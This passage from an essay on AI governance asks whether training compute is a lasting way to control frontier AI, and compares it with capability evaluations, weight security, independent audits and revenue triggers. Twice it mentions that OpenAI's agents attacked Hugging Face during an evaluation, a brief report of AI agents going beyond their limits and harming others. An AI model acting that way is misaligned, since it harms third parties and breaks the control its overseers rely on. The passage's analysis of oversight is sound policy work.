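These delays assume that the group trains its own model and that its supply of chips never improves. The delay is shorter if the group can distil a frontier model, and it ends the day someone steals or publishes the weights.

A delay of a few years could be very useful. Maintainers could fix old software, governments could make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, and developers could learn which safeguards work before many people have equally capable models. But somebody has to do this work. If a hospital keeps using the same unpatched scanner, a four-year delay only postpones the risk.

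The argument also depends on scaling, the practice of getting better models by using more compute. Scaling may slow if developers run short of good data. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that language models would use up the public supply of human writing between 2026 and 2032. Developers can also generate artificial data, however. If extra compute stopped helping, smaller developers would catch up, and regulators could no longer find the most capable models by looking for the biggest clusters.

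### Evaluations, weights, audits and revenue

Governments can also control frontier AI by evaluating what models can do. Evaluations can catch a small specialised model that any compute threshold would miss, and they don't go out of date when training becomes cheaper. But testers can miss an ability if they don't give the model the right tools or instructions. They also need a finished or nearly finished model, which may be too late, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Tests by skilled people are expensive, so regulators need a rule for choosing which of the thousands of published models to test, and training compute is the most practical one they have for general-purpose models.

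Securing a model's weights protects the money and time spent training it. A thief who copies the weights of a model that cost $100 million to train has to pay only for the chips to run it. Developers can limit who has access to the weights, watch for unusually large transfers, and keep the most sensitive systems off the internet. The AI Act requires this kind of protection for models with systemic risk. Weight security also complements chip controls, which achieve little if a rival government can steal models it can't train. Much of the work is ordinary computer security, though, and it's irrelevant to models whose developers publish the weights.

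Independent audits check whether a developer has kept its promises. METR's investigation at OpenAI revealed things that counting chips could not have, but only within the limits that OpenAI set. Auditors would be much more independent if they had a legal right to see records, interview staff and publish their findings. Audits are common in banking and aviation, so only their content is specific to AI. They will stay useful however cheap training becomes, provided the auditors understand systems that change every few months.

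A revenue trigger, such as California's $500 million, applies duties to companies that can afford them. Revenue is easy to verify, and companies don't try to reduce it as they do their use of compute. But revenue doesn't measure danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell could train a frontier model and still fall below the limit, and so could a government laboratory. California reduces this mismatch between revenue and danger by adding a compute threshold, so a rich company that uses AI only to sort mail has no duties under the law.

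### How far the claim holds

Compute is largely specific to AI, at least in the form current laws use. Only a system that learns from data has any training compute, and nothing except a very large AI model approaches 10²⁵ FLOP. Chip controls are less precise, because scientists also use these chips to simulate weather and molecules. The November rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which suggest things to buy or watch, so officials already have to distinguish between uses of the same hardware. But compute isn't the only means of control specific to AI. Dangerous-capability evaluations and protection of model weights have no real equivalent for a payroll program.

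Compute is the main lasting means of control specific to AI, but only as a filter on developers. It is the best available way to identify early which developers need attention, and the only one of these means that can stop a hostile government from training its own model. It does very little to make a model safe, and counting OpenAI's chips, for example, would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

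The claim is weakest in calling compute a lasting means of control. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about two years, so any figure in a law needs review at least that often. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. California's officials must review their definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. Regulators should still be able to use compute to track who is at the frontier for as long as larger training runs produce better models and a few companies make the chips. But limits on compute can't permanently keep a particular capability from everyone else, because a much smaller cluster will be enough a few years later, and a single leak can make even that cluster unnecessary.
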